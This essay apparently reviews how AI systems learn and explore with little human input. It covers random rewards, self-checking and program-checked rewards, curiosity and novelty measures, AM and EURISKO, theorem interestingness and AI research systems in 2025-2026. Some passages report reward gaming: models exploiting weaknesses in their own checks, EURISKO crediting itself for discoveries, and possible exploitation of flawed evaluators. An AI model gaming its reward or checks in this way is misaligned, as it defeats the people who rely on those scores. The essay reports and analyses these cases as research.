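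A random reward contains no information, so on average it shouldn't push a model in any direction. Shao and colleagues attributed the push they saw to *clipping*, a common safeguard that limits how much each update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, but the upper limit has no effect on a token at 90%, because it would be 108%. This asymmetry favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which seems to help it with maths, and they argued that random rewards strengthened this tendency.

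*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. In that case, random rewards have much the same effect as rewards for confidence.

Another explanation is that the model's training data already included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards make Qwen models retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. Memorisation would also explain why the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test, and why Llama and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse.

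Memorisation may not fully explain the gains, because other researchers have found them in models outside the Qwen family. They argue that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit because more of their initial attempts are right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this with two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one with some further training. Both learned from the same responses and the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed, so the difference must depend on what each model already contained rather than on the quality of the responses. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

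All these explanations attribute the improvement to the model's earlier training, which for these models included a huge amount of human writing. An experiment can therefore remove every human answer from the last stage of training and still depend on answers that people wrote years earlier. To show that a label-free reward taught a model something, researchers need to compare it with a random reward and use problems that are newer than the model.

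### Letting a program check the answers

He and colleagues expect external rewards to work better in the long run, because a proof checker doesn't become less reliable when the model changes. Their test used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. A solution can take many attempts to find but can be checked with a line of arithmetic.

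Two small Qwen3 models trained on 4,000 of these puzzles both solved more new puzzles than copies trained with a confidence reward. About 200 updates into training, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit weaknesses in the check. Their accuracy then recovered while the true success rate kept rising.

The model did the checking itself, but it relied on a written prompt that listed the rules, such as using every number exactly once. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of the two prompts tested. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and the share of puzzles it solved rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The experiment supports the idea that checking is easier than solving, but people still had to specify what counts as a solution, and the prompt's wording affected the results.

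Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also removed the human-written problems. In their system, one language model invents programming tasks and then tries to solve them, and the programming language Python checks the results. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. Take a program that sorts a list and returns the second number. With the input 5, 2, 9, its output is 5. Hiding one part at a time gives three kinds of task:

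- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that makes the program produce the output
- write the program, given examples of inputs and outputs

Python runs each invented program to get the true output, so nobody has to supply an answer. The model also earns a reward for inventing useful tasks. If it solves a task in a share s of its attempts, the reward for having proposed it is

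1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

A task the model solves in one attempt out of eight therefore earns 0.875, and one it solves in seven out of eight earns 0.125. Impossible and trivial tasks earn nothing. The formula gives the highest reward to tasks the model can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

The system reportedly scored an average of 1.8 points higher across maths and coding than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. Two versions with 7 billion parameters improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points in maths, although they were trained only on code. Total gains increased with model size: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. These are the developers' own figures, for models that are small by current standards.

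The name *Absolute Zero* refers only to the data in this last stage. The system started from pretrained models, and the choice of model mattered. A version specialised for code began 3.6 points behind the general one in maths and finished 0.7 points ahead. People also chose the three kinds of task and the formula for difficulty.

Other systems that invent their own tasks lack such a checker. In R-Zero, for example, one model proposes problems on which another is about 50% certain, and a majority vote among the second model's answers decides which one to reward. He and colleagues class this as an intrinsic reward. If their analysis is right, inventing more problems won't stop the model from becoming confident in its own mistakes.

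A reliable checker makes it possible to train on many more problems. DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of maths problems that a program had translated into a formal language, in which a proof checker can test every step. People still supplied most of the problems, but they didn't have to write the proofs.

External checkers can fail too. For example, a program's tests may leave out an important case. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a model can exploit a checker's error only if it is strong enough to produce the response that triggers the error. A stronger model might find that response, so a checker that worked well at first can stop working as the model improves, even if the checker never changes.

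### What people still supplied

These experiments show that models can be trained without human-provided answers. In *Absolute Zero*, people didn't write the questions either. But people still chose each experiment's domain, and they chose chess, maths and programming partly because a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Nobody has an equally reliable program for deciding whether an essay is insightful. Even majority voting needs answers that a program can compare, which He et al. note is a problem for many ordinary tasks.

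The language models also needed pretraining. AlphaZero didn't, so a system can learn without pretraining on human data, at least in a game with exact rules and as many practice matches as the computer can play. It's less clear whether a system could learn mathematics or programming from random initial parameters, because an untrained system that almost never solves a problem almost never receives a reward.

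The human choices behind AlphaZero, like those behind DiscoRL, were too general to give much support to Dunietz's claim. The rules of chess include nothing about sacrificing a queen for a long-term advantage. The people who supplied the rules couldn't have listed the patterns worth finding, since some were new to world champions. AlphaZero is therefore strong evidence that people can specify what counts as success without knowing which patterns lead to it.

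## Exploration without a fixed goal, and how machines judge what is interesting

AlphaZero could find a queen sacrifice that nobody had asked for because chess has a test of success. A child playing in a sandpit has no such test, nor does a mathematician who makes up a definition without knowing its use. To get programs to explore like this, researchers replace the goal with a measure of how promising something looks.

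### Surprise and the noisy television

An early proposal was to reward a program for its own mistakes. The program predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the error:

reward = ‖observation − prediction‖².

An agent rewarded for its own prediction errors seeks out places where it predicts badly, learns to predict them, and moves on. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents with this kind of reward in 54 environments, many of them Atari games, without giving them access to the score. The agents still scored well in many games. The researchers suggested that this is partly because people design games so that players who make progress keep seeing new things. If so, the agents still had some human guidance through the design of the games.

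This reward fails when what the program observes is purely random. Suppose each dot on a television screen is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 and the reward for watching never falls. Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel at random, which drastically slowed its learning of the maze.

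*Learning progress* avoids this trap by rewarding the fall in the error instead of the error itself. The numbers here are made up:

| The program watches | Earlier error | Error now | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a lamp that blinks regularly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a television showing noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| a swinging pendulum | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

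A program can also measure how far an observation changes its beliefs. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a coin being fair or double-headed. One toss that lands heads raises the probability of "double-headed" to 2/3, and the KL divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones is 0.08 bits. If the program is already certain that the coin is fair, further tosses are still unpredictable, but they score zero because they don't change its beliefs.

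### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, proposed measuring progress by how much shorter a program can make its description of everything it has observed. The description has two parts:

total length = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model.

An observation is interesting to the extent that learning from it reduces the total number of bits needed to store the program's model and its data. Suppose a program has stored 100 heights of a falling ball at 10 bits each, or 1,000 bits in all. It then discovers the law of falling bodies, which takes 150 bits to write down and leaves a correction of 3 bits per height. The new total is 450 bits, so the discovery saved 550. The program learns nothing more about the law from a second ball that falls in the same way, and television noise is never interesting by this measure because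 no model shortens it.

This fits many scientific discoveries well, but a program has to do the learning before it can tell whether it was worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore ask whether past progress can predict future progress. They consider the shortest description of some data that a search can find with a given amount of effort. As the effort grows, this length stays flat for a while and then drops whenever the search finds a new regularity. If the last drop came s units of effort ago, the probability of another is roughly

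2^(−s),

with a correction to the exponent that grows with the logarithm of the length of the data. Ignoring the correction, the chance is about one in a thousand after 10 units without progress and one in a million after 20. The size and number of earlier drops make hardly any difference. That is a surprising result, because existing methods often go by how large the latest gain was.

The result depends on the prior. With Solomonoff's prior, which favours data that short programs can produce, another drop is far more likely than with a prior that depends only on the length of the data. If the search could still save up to 21 bits, another drop is about 20 times as likely and the expected progress is about 105 times as large. With a prior that also penalises long running times, the expected progress is close to zero. So even a program that estimates its own prospects has to rely on an assumption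 about what sort of world it is in.

The unit of effort is also extreme, because each further unit allows as many steps as any halting program one bit longer could take, a number that grows faster than any computer can calculate. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple programming systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. The largest test covered about 2.3 billion programs. In all three systems, recent progress was a sign of further progress. The researchers didn't test whether people would find the same data interesting.

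### Novelty search and the maze

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley dropped prediction altogether. In *novelty search*, which they described in full in 2011, a program keeps whatever behaves differently from what it has seen before. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours found so far:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × (the sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours).

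In one experiment, small neural networks steered simulated robots through two mazes, and an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly selected some of these networks and varied them. In the harder maze, the robots had to move away from the exit before they could reach it, so an algorithm that selected the robots that ended up closest to the exit got stuck in dead ends and solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search, which received no information about the exit, solved it in 39.

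But Lehman and Stanley had to choose how to measure the distance between behaviours. They described each robot's behaviour by the two coordinates of its final position. A behaviour was therefore novel if the robot ended up somewhere new, and in a closed maze a program that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. If they had counted the robot's turns instead, a robot could have scored as novel by spinning on the spot. Similarity in general depends on a choice of which properties count, as the ugly duckling theorem shows.

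Novelty search also depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could find endless new places outside, and both novelty search and the search for the exit failed in nearly all runs.

A program can learn its own description of behaviour. In 2019 Antoine Cully used an autoencoder to compress a robot's sensor data into a few numbers and measured novelty using those numbers. With this method, a person no longer needs to know that position matters, but the result depends on what the autoencoder keeps, which its training data and objective determine.

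Somebody also has to decide what to compare a behaviour with before calling it novel. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) examined agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with three measures of novelty labelled "within", "peers" and "human". Two agents whose users prized continued novelty both scored near the top on "within" and much lower on "peers", but on "human" one was at the 79th percentile and the other at the 18th. The paper's interviews also suggest that users who valued novelty for its own sake tended to have agents that scored high on "within", though a correlation among a few dozen users can't establish that their attitude caused the high scores.

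### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat tried to write down what makes an idea interesting. His program AM, the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, started with about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb (heuristics). The heuristics proposed new concepts, looked for examples and conjectures, and rated how interesting each concept was. AM worked on whatever had the highest rating.

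It reached prime numbers roughly like this:

1. It had already found multiplication, and from that the divisors of a number.
2. One heuristic recommended looking at extreme cases, so AM collected the numbers with very few divisors.
3. Numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes, kept turning up in new conjectures, and their rating rose.

AM went on to propose that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, but it contributed little after that. Lenat blamed its heuristics, which he had written for sets and which worked less well for numbers.

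In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's published accounts of AM did not match what the program did, and that some of its steps looked tailored to particular discoveries. Lenat and John Seely Brown replied that year that AM's success came largely from the way it stored concepts, as short programs in Lisp. Because Lisp has close ties to mathematical logic, a small change to one meaningful concept often produced another. If they were right, much of the mathematics was in the encoding before AM started. A user could also interrupt AM to name a concept or express an interest in it, which raised that concept's priority.

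Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could modify and rate its own rules. It designed a fleet that won a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981. Lenat had gone through its results after each night's run and thrown out the bad ones. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone. This is only his own estimate, but it counts against any claim that EURISKO judged its ideas without help.

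EURISKO was also an early example of a program exploiting its own measure of interest. One of its heuristics got a very high rating by looking for valuable discoveries and adding itself to the list of their creators.

Later programs used other hand-made criteria. HR, for example, scored mathematical concepts and conjectures for novelty, surprisingness, applicability and comprehensibility. In 2025 Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write and improve the program that rates concepts, keeping versions that led to more concepts being discovered. The researchers no longer had to define what makes a concept interesting, but they still chose the aim of finding more concepts.

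### Asking a language model what people would find interesting

Lehman and Stanley later lost confidence in formulas of this kind. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which they co-wrote, argues that programs that optimise a fixed measure of interest tend to score well on it without doing what it was meant to encourage. An agent rewarded for learning progress could rearrange cutlery forever, because each slightly different arrangement is new and learnable. The paper proposes using a language model to judge what is interesting, because it has been trained on a great deal of writing about what interested or bored people.

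OMNI works as follows:

1. For each task, keep two running averages of the agent's success rate, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly.
2. Give the task a weight that grows with the difference between them. (A fall in success counts as well, so that the agent practises what it is forgetting.)
3. Ask the language model which tasks are interesting, given what the agent can already do.
4. Multiply the weight of each boring task by 0.001, and draw the next task at random in proportion to the weights.

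The researchers tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They used 15 tasks that they considered interesting, 90 boring ones such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete.

| Tasks chosen by | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned (of 105 possible) |
|---|---|---|
| chance | 3 | 4 |
| learning progress | 9 | 55 |
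| learning progress and the language model | 14 | 82 |

The last column is the best argument for the method, because OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it seldom practised them. The experiment is weaker evidence about human taste, because Zhang and colleagues had decided which tasks were interesting and gave GPT-3 examples of such choices in the prompt. A filter that skipped repetitions might have done as well on these tasks, though the language model also coped with boring tasks that combined or reworded earlier ones.

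*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has the language model invent the tasks as well. The model proposes a task for a simulated robot, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and writes the code for the bridge and the reward. In a second query, the model compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. Otherwise, the robot trains on the task, and the system stores the outcome to use when proposing further tasks. In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the model rejected one at the second query.

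When Faldor and colleagues removed all requests for interesting tasks, the system produced a narrower range of tasks. They report this as statistically significant, but they ran each version only three times. If each run counts as one observation, that is too few for an exact version of their test to give a p-value below 0.05. Their other measure counts tasks that were learnable and that a language model judged interesting, which favors a system that prompts a language model for interesting tasks. They also asked 50 people to judge whether the robots had completed their tasks, but not whether the tasks were interesting.

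Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that a language model used in this way predicts what a person would want to learn next, which may not help a machine with different knowledge. The model may also be a poor guide in areas that people haven't explored. Another danger is that a program learns to produce whatever the model rates highly, whether or not it is interesting. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) propose using a language model to rate the results of automated psychology experiments, but warn that it could reward "theatrical novelty". They recommend combining several criteria, such as whether a finding holds in other tasks and populations.

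### Which theorems mathematicians single out

None of these systems compared its judgments with a large record of what people had chosen. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) makes that comparison for mathematics. It is a single-author preprint, so its figures still need independent confirmation.

Most of the data come from Mathlib, a library of mathematics written for the proof checker Lean. It contains about 237,000 theorems written by people, and they single some of them out in three ways:

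- **Marked**: the documentation of a file names the theorem among its main results (3,205 theorems).
- **Listed**: the theorem is on one of four lists, for instance of famous theorems or of what undergraduates should know (414).
- **Named**: a comment gives the theorem a name, such as Fermat's little theorem (1,684).

These groups overlap very little. For each theorem, Gangloff calculated 15 features that are available as soon as somebody has proved it, such as the length of the statement, the number of earlier results stacked beneath the proof, and the range of subfields the proof draws on. The model gives each feature φ a weight w and estimates

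P(people single out the theorem) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁φ₁ + … + w₁₅φ₁₅)),

where b reflects how rare such theorems are. Each feature is a percentile within the theorem's own subfield, and Gangloff tested the model on files that it hadn't trained on.

The score is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a theorem people singled out above another theorem from the same subfield that they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, Gangloff asked Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model from 2024, to rate the same theorems from 0 to 9 with their names hidden.

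| Ranked by | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| surprise of the statement to a language model | 0.491 | 0.298 | 0.295 |
| novelty compared with earlier results | 0.554 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| length of the proof relative to the statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| number of layers of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| all 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| language-model judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
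| features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The first rows come closest to testing the formulas from earlier research. Novelty, measured by how far a theorem lies from the most similar earlier one, was hardly better than guessing. Theorems that people listed and named were usually less surprising to a language model than the others, the opposite of what a surprise formula would predict. This may be partly because famous theorems appeared in the model's training text. Still, an explorer that kept only the most surprising theorems would discard many that mathematicians value. The length of the proof relative to the statement, which one recent discovery system uses as its only criterion, did much better than novelty or surprise but much worse than the full set of features.

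The table makes the features look better against the judge than it should, because they include facts about the proof, while the judge saw only the statement. When the judge also saw the proofs, on a set of about 24,000 theorems, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems and better on listed ones (0.820 against 0.775). Gangloff's explanation is that the judge has information about which results mathematicians teach and survey, which no measurement of a theorem can provide. A more recent model might do better still.

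### How much of the taste is common

Gangloff also fitted a single set of weights to all three groups and measured how much of the signal it kept:

share kept = (AUROC with the common weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − 0.5).

For marked theorems this is (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5) = 91%, compared with 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. The common weights favour short statements with long proofs that build on many layers of earlier results from several subfields. Weights fitted to a single subfield predicted choices in that subfield no better than weights fitted to all of them.

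These percentages are high partly because the common weights were trained on all three groups. Weights trained on named theorems alone reach 0.706 on marked ones, which is 73% of the signal. Mathematicians also have individual tastes. When Gangloff divided the papers of about 500 mathematicians into halves and estimated each author's preferences from each half, the two estimates resembled each other four to six times as much as those from random sets of papers in the same field. But these personal differences were small compared with the preferences the authors shared.

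People who work on the same library might share habits that other mathematicians don't have, so Gangloff applied Mathlib's weights, for only five features, to two other libraries. In one, Metamath, they predicted which theorems belong to a well-known list of 100 almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). On results with an ordinary name, such as the commutative law, they did worse than guessing (0.416). Those results are elementary, and the weights give higher scores to deep ones.

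The method has clear limits outside the ranking of formal theorems:

- **Ordinary papers.** In 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018, Gangloff tried to predict which results the authors would state in the introduction. Features of the statement reached only 0.529 and features of the proof 0.626, compared with 0.669 for the judge. An informal proof leaves out many of the links to earlier results that the Mathlib features rely on.
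- **Definitions.** Features of a new definition predicted whether its file would present it as a main one with an AUROC of only 0.609. The judge did worse (0.549), and measures of how much later work used the definition did better (0.677).
- **Close variants.** A language model wrote duller versions of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker statements. The features first seemed good at finding the original, but mainly because the text before it in the file had prepared the reader for it. Without that clue, they ranked the original first in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for guessing, and even this small gain seems to come from recognising how the language model writes variants.

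The last limit matters a lot for a program that explores by itself. The program could recognise that a theorem is important but could not tell whether it had stated the theorem in the best form, and judging that is a large part of a mathematician's work.

Famous theorems may also have their own files and careful documentation because they became famous. To reduce this problem, Gangloff went back to earlier versions of Mathlib and predicted which theorems people would later add to the lists. Half of the theorems added within two and a half years had ranked in roughly the top 12%. The judge again did better, although many of these theorems were already classics that weren't yet on the lists. Predicting which results later papers would cite was harder (0.569 for the features and 0.591 for the judge).

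### Learning people's taste, or doing without it

A machine can learn a useful part of what mathematicians value without needing them to explain it. Gangloff chose the features, but the weights came from the record of people's choices. This counts against the version of Dunietz's claim in which somebody must be able to state which patterns are worth finding. The machine still depends on people having made such choices, and mathematics has an unusually good record of them. Nobody has shown that the same approach works in a field where people disagree more or rarely record their choices.

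Whether a machine can do without human taste depends on what the exploration is for. Novelty search got robots out of a maze, and surprise alone was enough to play many video games, so a program can learn something useful without a way to judge what matters. In those cases, though, people had chosen a small world where almost anything new was likely to help. In mathematics there are endless true, new and learnable statements, and the scores for novelty and surprise suggest that a program guided by either would collect very different theorems from the ones people keep.

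A program that disagrees with mathematicians about which theorems are interesting doesn't necessarily have worse judgment. Gangloff's test counts every theorem that people have overlooked as uninteresting, so a program with better judgment than mathematicians would lose points for finding valuable theorems they had missed. Recognizing that better judgment would require another test of value, such as whether the program's theorems help solve problems that people couldn't solve before.

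People seem to value definitions largely for their use, so Gangloff proposes that an exploring program keep a new definition provisionally and see what it helps to prove. The program could run this test without asking anyone. But it would measure only how useful the definition is for proving its own theorems, and a definition can be indispensable to a theory that nobody has any reason to study.

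## Observed practice: who sets the problems that AI research systems solve

A program that kept definitions because they helped it prove theorems would be setting some of its own questions. The best-known AI research systems of 2025 and 2026 did little of this. People chose the questions, and machines did more and more of the work and sometimes checked the answers.

The table compares six cases. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system from 2025 that improves computer programs by trial and selection. The gluon result is a proof in theoretical physics from early 2026. FrontierMath Erdős is a test made up of unsolved mathematical problems, and the October manuscripts are 722 papers by an unreleased OpenAI model. The last two cases, both about research on AI itself, are tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to coding agents and a study that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026.

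| Case | Who chose the question | Who wrote the score | Who did the work | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | the user | usually the user | language models that rewrite code | the user's evaluator program |
| Gluon result | a physicist | nobody | two OpenAI models | physicists, by hand |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Paul Erdős and others posed the problems, and one mathematician selected them | people and an AI wrote the formal statements | GPT-6 Astra | a proof checker |
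| October manuscripts | OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems | no common score | an unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI, a proof checker for some results, and mathematicians who are still reading |
| OpenAI's research tasks | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI | coding agents, often with human help | an AI classifier |
| Kirgis and colleagues | the authors of two unpublished papers | the same authors, by their verdict | AI agents | the same authors |

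### AlphaEvolve and its evaluator

AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model alters some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) says that a person provides the task instructions, a first example of the code, and the evaluator before the cycle starts.

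Suppose someone wants to fit 11 equal circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make them as large as possible. The evaluator could run each program, check that no circle overlaps another or crosses the edge, and return the radius as the score. The person who writes this check doesn't need to know what a good arrangement looks like. But any mistake in the check becomes part of the objective. If it ignored overlaps smaller than 0.001, AlphaEvolve could improve its score by making every circle slightly too big.

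*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts writing evaluators for AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that steered it towards valid solutions. The paper compares this to ordinary science, where many details of an experiment emerge only once it is under way. So the experts seem to have recognised bad answers before they could write rules to exclude them. This is a problem for the idea that people specify the patterns in advance, but it also shows how much human judgment went into the scoring.

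*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* says that the user "typically" provides the evaluator, but nothing in the cycle requires a person to write it. A language model could write one, though someone or something would still have to decide whether it measured anything worthwhile.

The gluon result had no evaluator, but the physicists still had to choose a suitable question. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how the physicist Andrew Strominger picked a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. He and his colleagues had failed to solve it but understood it well enough to state it clearly. ChatGPT-5.2 pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Because Strominger chose a problem he could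 state clearly, this is a poor test of how AI handles the vague questions researchers often start with.

### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

Erdős, who died in 1996, was famous for posing problems as well as solving them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 of Erdős's problems. Of these, 652 were still unsolved when the research organisation Epoch AI published *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). For the test, Bloom selected 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult.

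In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call the selection of problems "a very personal and subjective judgement". Bloom chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. His tastes clearly influenced the list, since seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

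The choice of problems affects how much their solutions matter. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure, and their solutions were simple modifications of well-known techniques. A system could therefore solve dozens of problems from the full list without doing anything mathematicians would care about.

Someone also has to decide exactly what each question means. The test requires the model to prove or disprove a statement written for Lean, a proof checker. Contributors to an open-source library had already written 50 of the 68 statements. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. When Erdős's wording was ambiguous, Bloom chose the interpretation that best captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest one.

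An earlier project shows why a proof checker can't make that choice. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on all 353 Erdős statements that people had formalised at the time. One problem concerned the density of a set of numbers, and density has more than one definition. The system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and the statement remains open under a third. All three versions are legitimate mathematical statements, so choosing the one that matters requires knowing what Erdős intended or which would be most useful.

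Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with bigger budgets. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

One of the three was among the oldest of Erdős's problems, dating from 1931. It asks how small the largest number in a set can be if every selection from the set has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n such numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by using matrices to construct sets whose largest number is as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which he found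 more natural.

Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures the ability to solve problems, "not to find them". They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder than proving them. Their warning is fair, but Litt's example partly counts in Astra's favour, because nobody helped the model during its attempts and it had to find its own lemmas.

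Problem 74, for example, concerns how many colours a certain kind of network needs if linked points must have different colours. Astra's proof removes links in stages until two colours are enough, then restores them in stages and shows that three colours still suffice. Erdős had not suggested these stages, and he and his co-authors had expected the opposite answer. So the model can come up with smaller questions that help answer a larger one, but the test doesn't show whether it could have come up with the larger one.

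AI systems are also quickly getting better at solving problems. The 68 problems tracked on Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) were all open in August, but by 29 October 2026 the page listed 17 as solved. OpenAI's release that month accounted for many of them.

Ease of checking also influences which questions people give to machines. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another set of unsolved problems, which mathematicians proposed and an editorial board rated for notability. Epoch accepted only problems whose solutions a computer could verify. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this excludes most open problems, because those problems require a proof of a general statement instead of a single object that a program can check. They can use Lean to include many of these, as long as its library contains the necessary definitions.

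### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI tests its models on open research problems during development, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The manuscripts of October 2026 came from one such test. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems and had expanded these tests because existing mathematics benchmarks had become too easy for its models. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

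The 4,000 problems therefore served mainly to measure the model. In another case, competition between two companies influenced the choice of problems, along with views about mathematical importance. OpenAI says it tried its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a reward of $1 million each, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

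OpenAI then published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answered one problem, the manuscripts would cover about 9% of the 4,000 problems. That isn't a success rate, because the model may also have solved problems whose answers OpenAI considered too minor to include.

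OpenAI says the model did almost all of the mathematics. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The Free Press Journal mentions two exceptions to the standard procedure. One was a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up people edited for readability.

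OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, so it's unclear how much people contributed. A prompt that only states a conjecture leaves the whole search to the model, while one that hints at a method could save it most of the work. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommends treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Lean can catch such errors, but it can't establish whether a theorem is new or worth proving.

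Even experts can struggle to make that judgment from the papers. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found one on a favourite problem so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. OpenAI asked outside experts to examine and explain its later results in computer science and physics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. One of these results is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain problems have no fast solution. The scientists who proposed the hypothesis are among those checking the claim.

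It can also be unclear how much of an AI result people had already worked out. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, scientists had found the question and some of the evidence before Claude became involved. There is a similar dispute over OpenAI's claim to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Information Age reports that two mathematicians who had been working on it accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies.

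### AI research inside the laboratories

AI companies have also published figures on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

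OpenAI sorted the text the agents produced by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Very little of it was high-level planning. This agrees with OpenAI's description, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. A one-sentence suggestion to drop a project could affect the research more than 10,000 lines of code written to carry it out.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often the agents succeeded at tasks with a known outcome. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had intervened at least once. Newer figures count only tasks that agents completed without such help. In TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), the estimated success rates are:

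| Length of the task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
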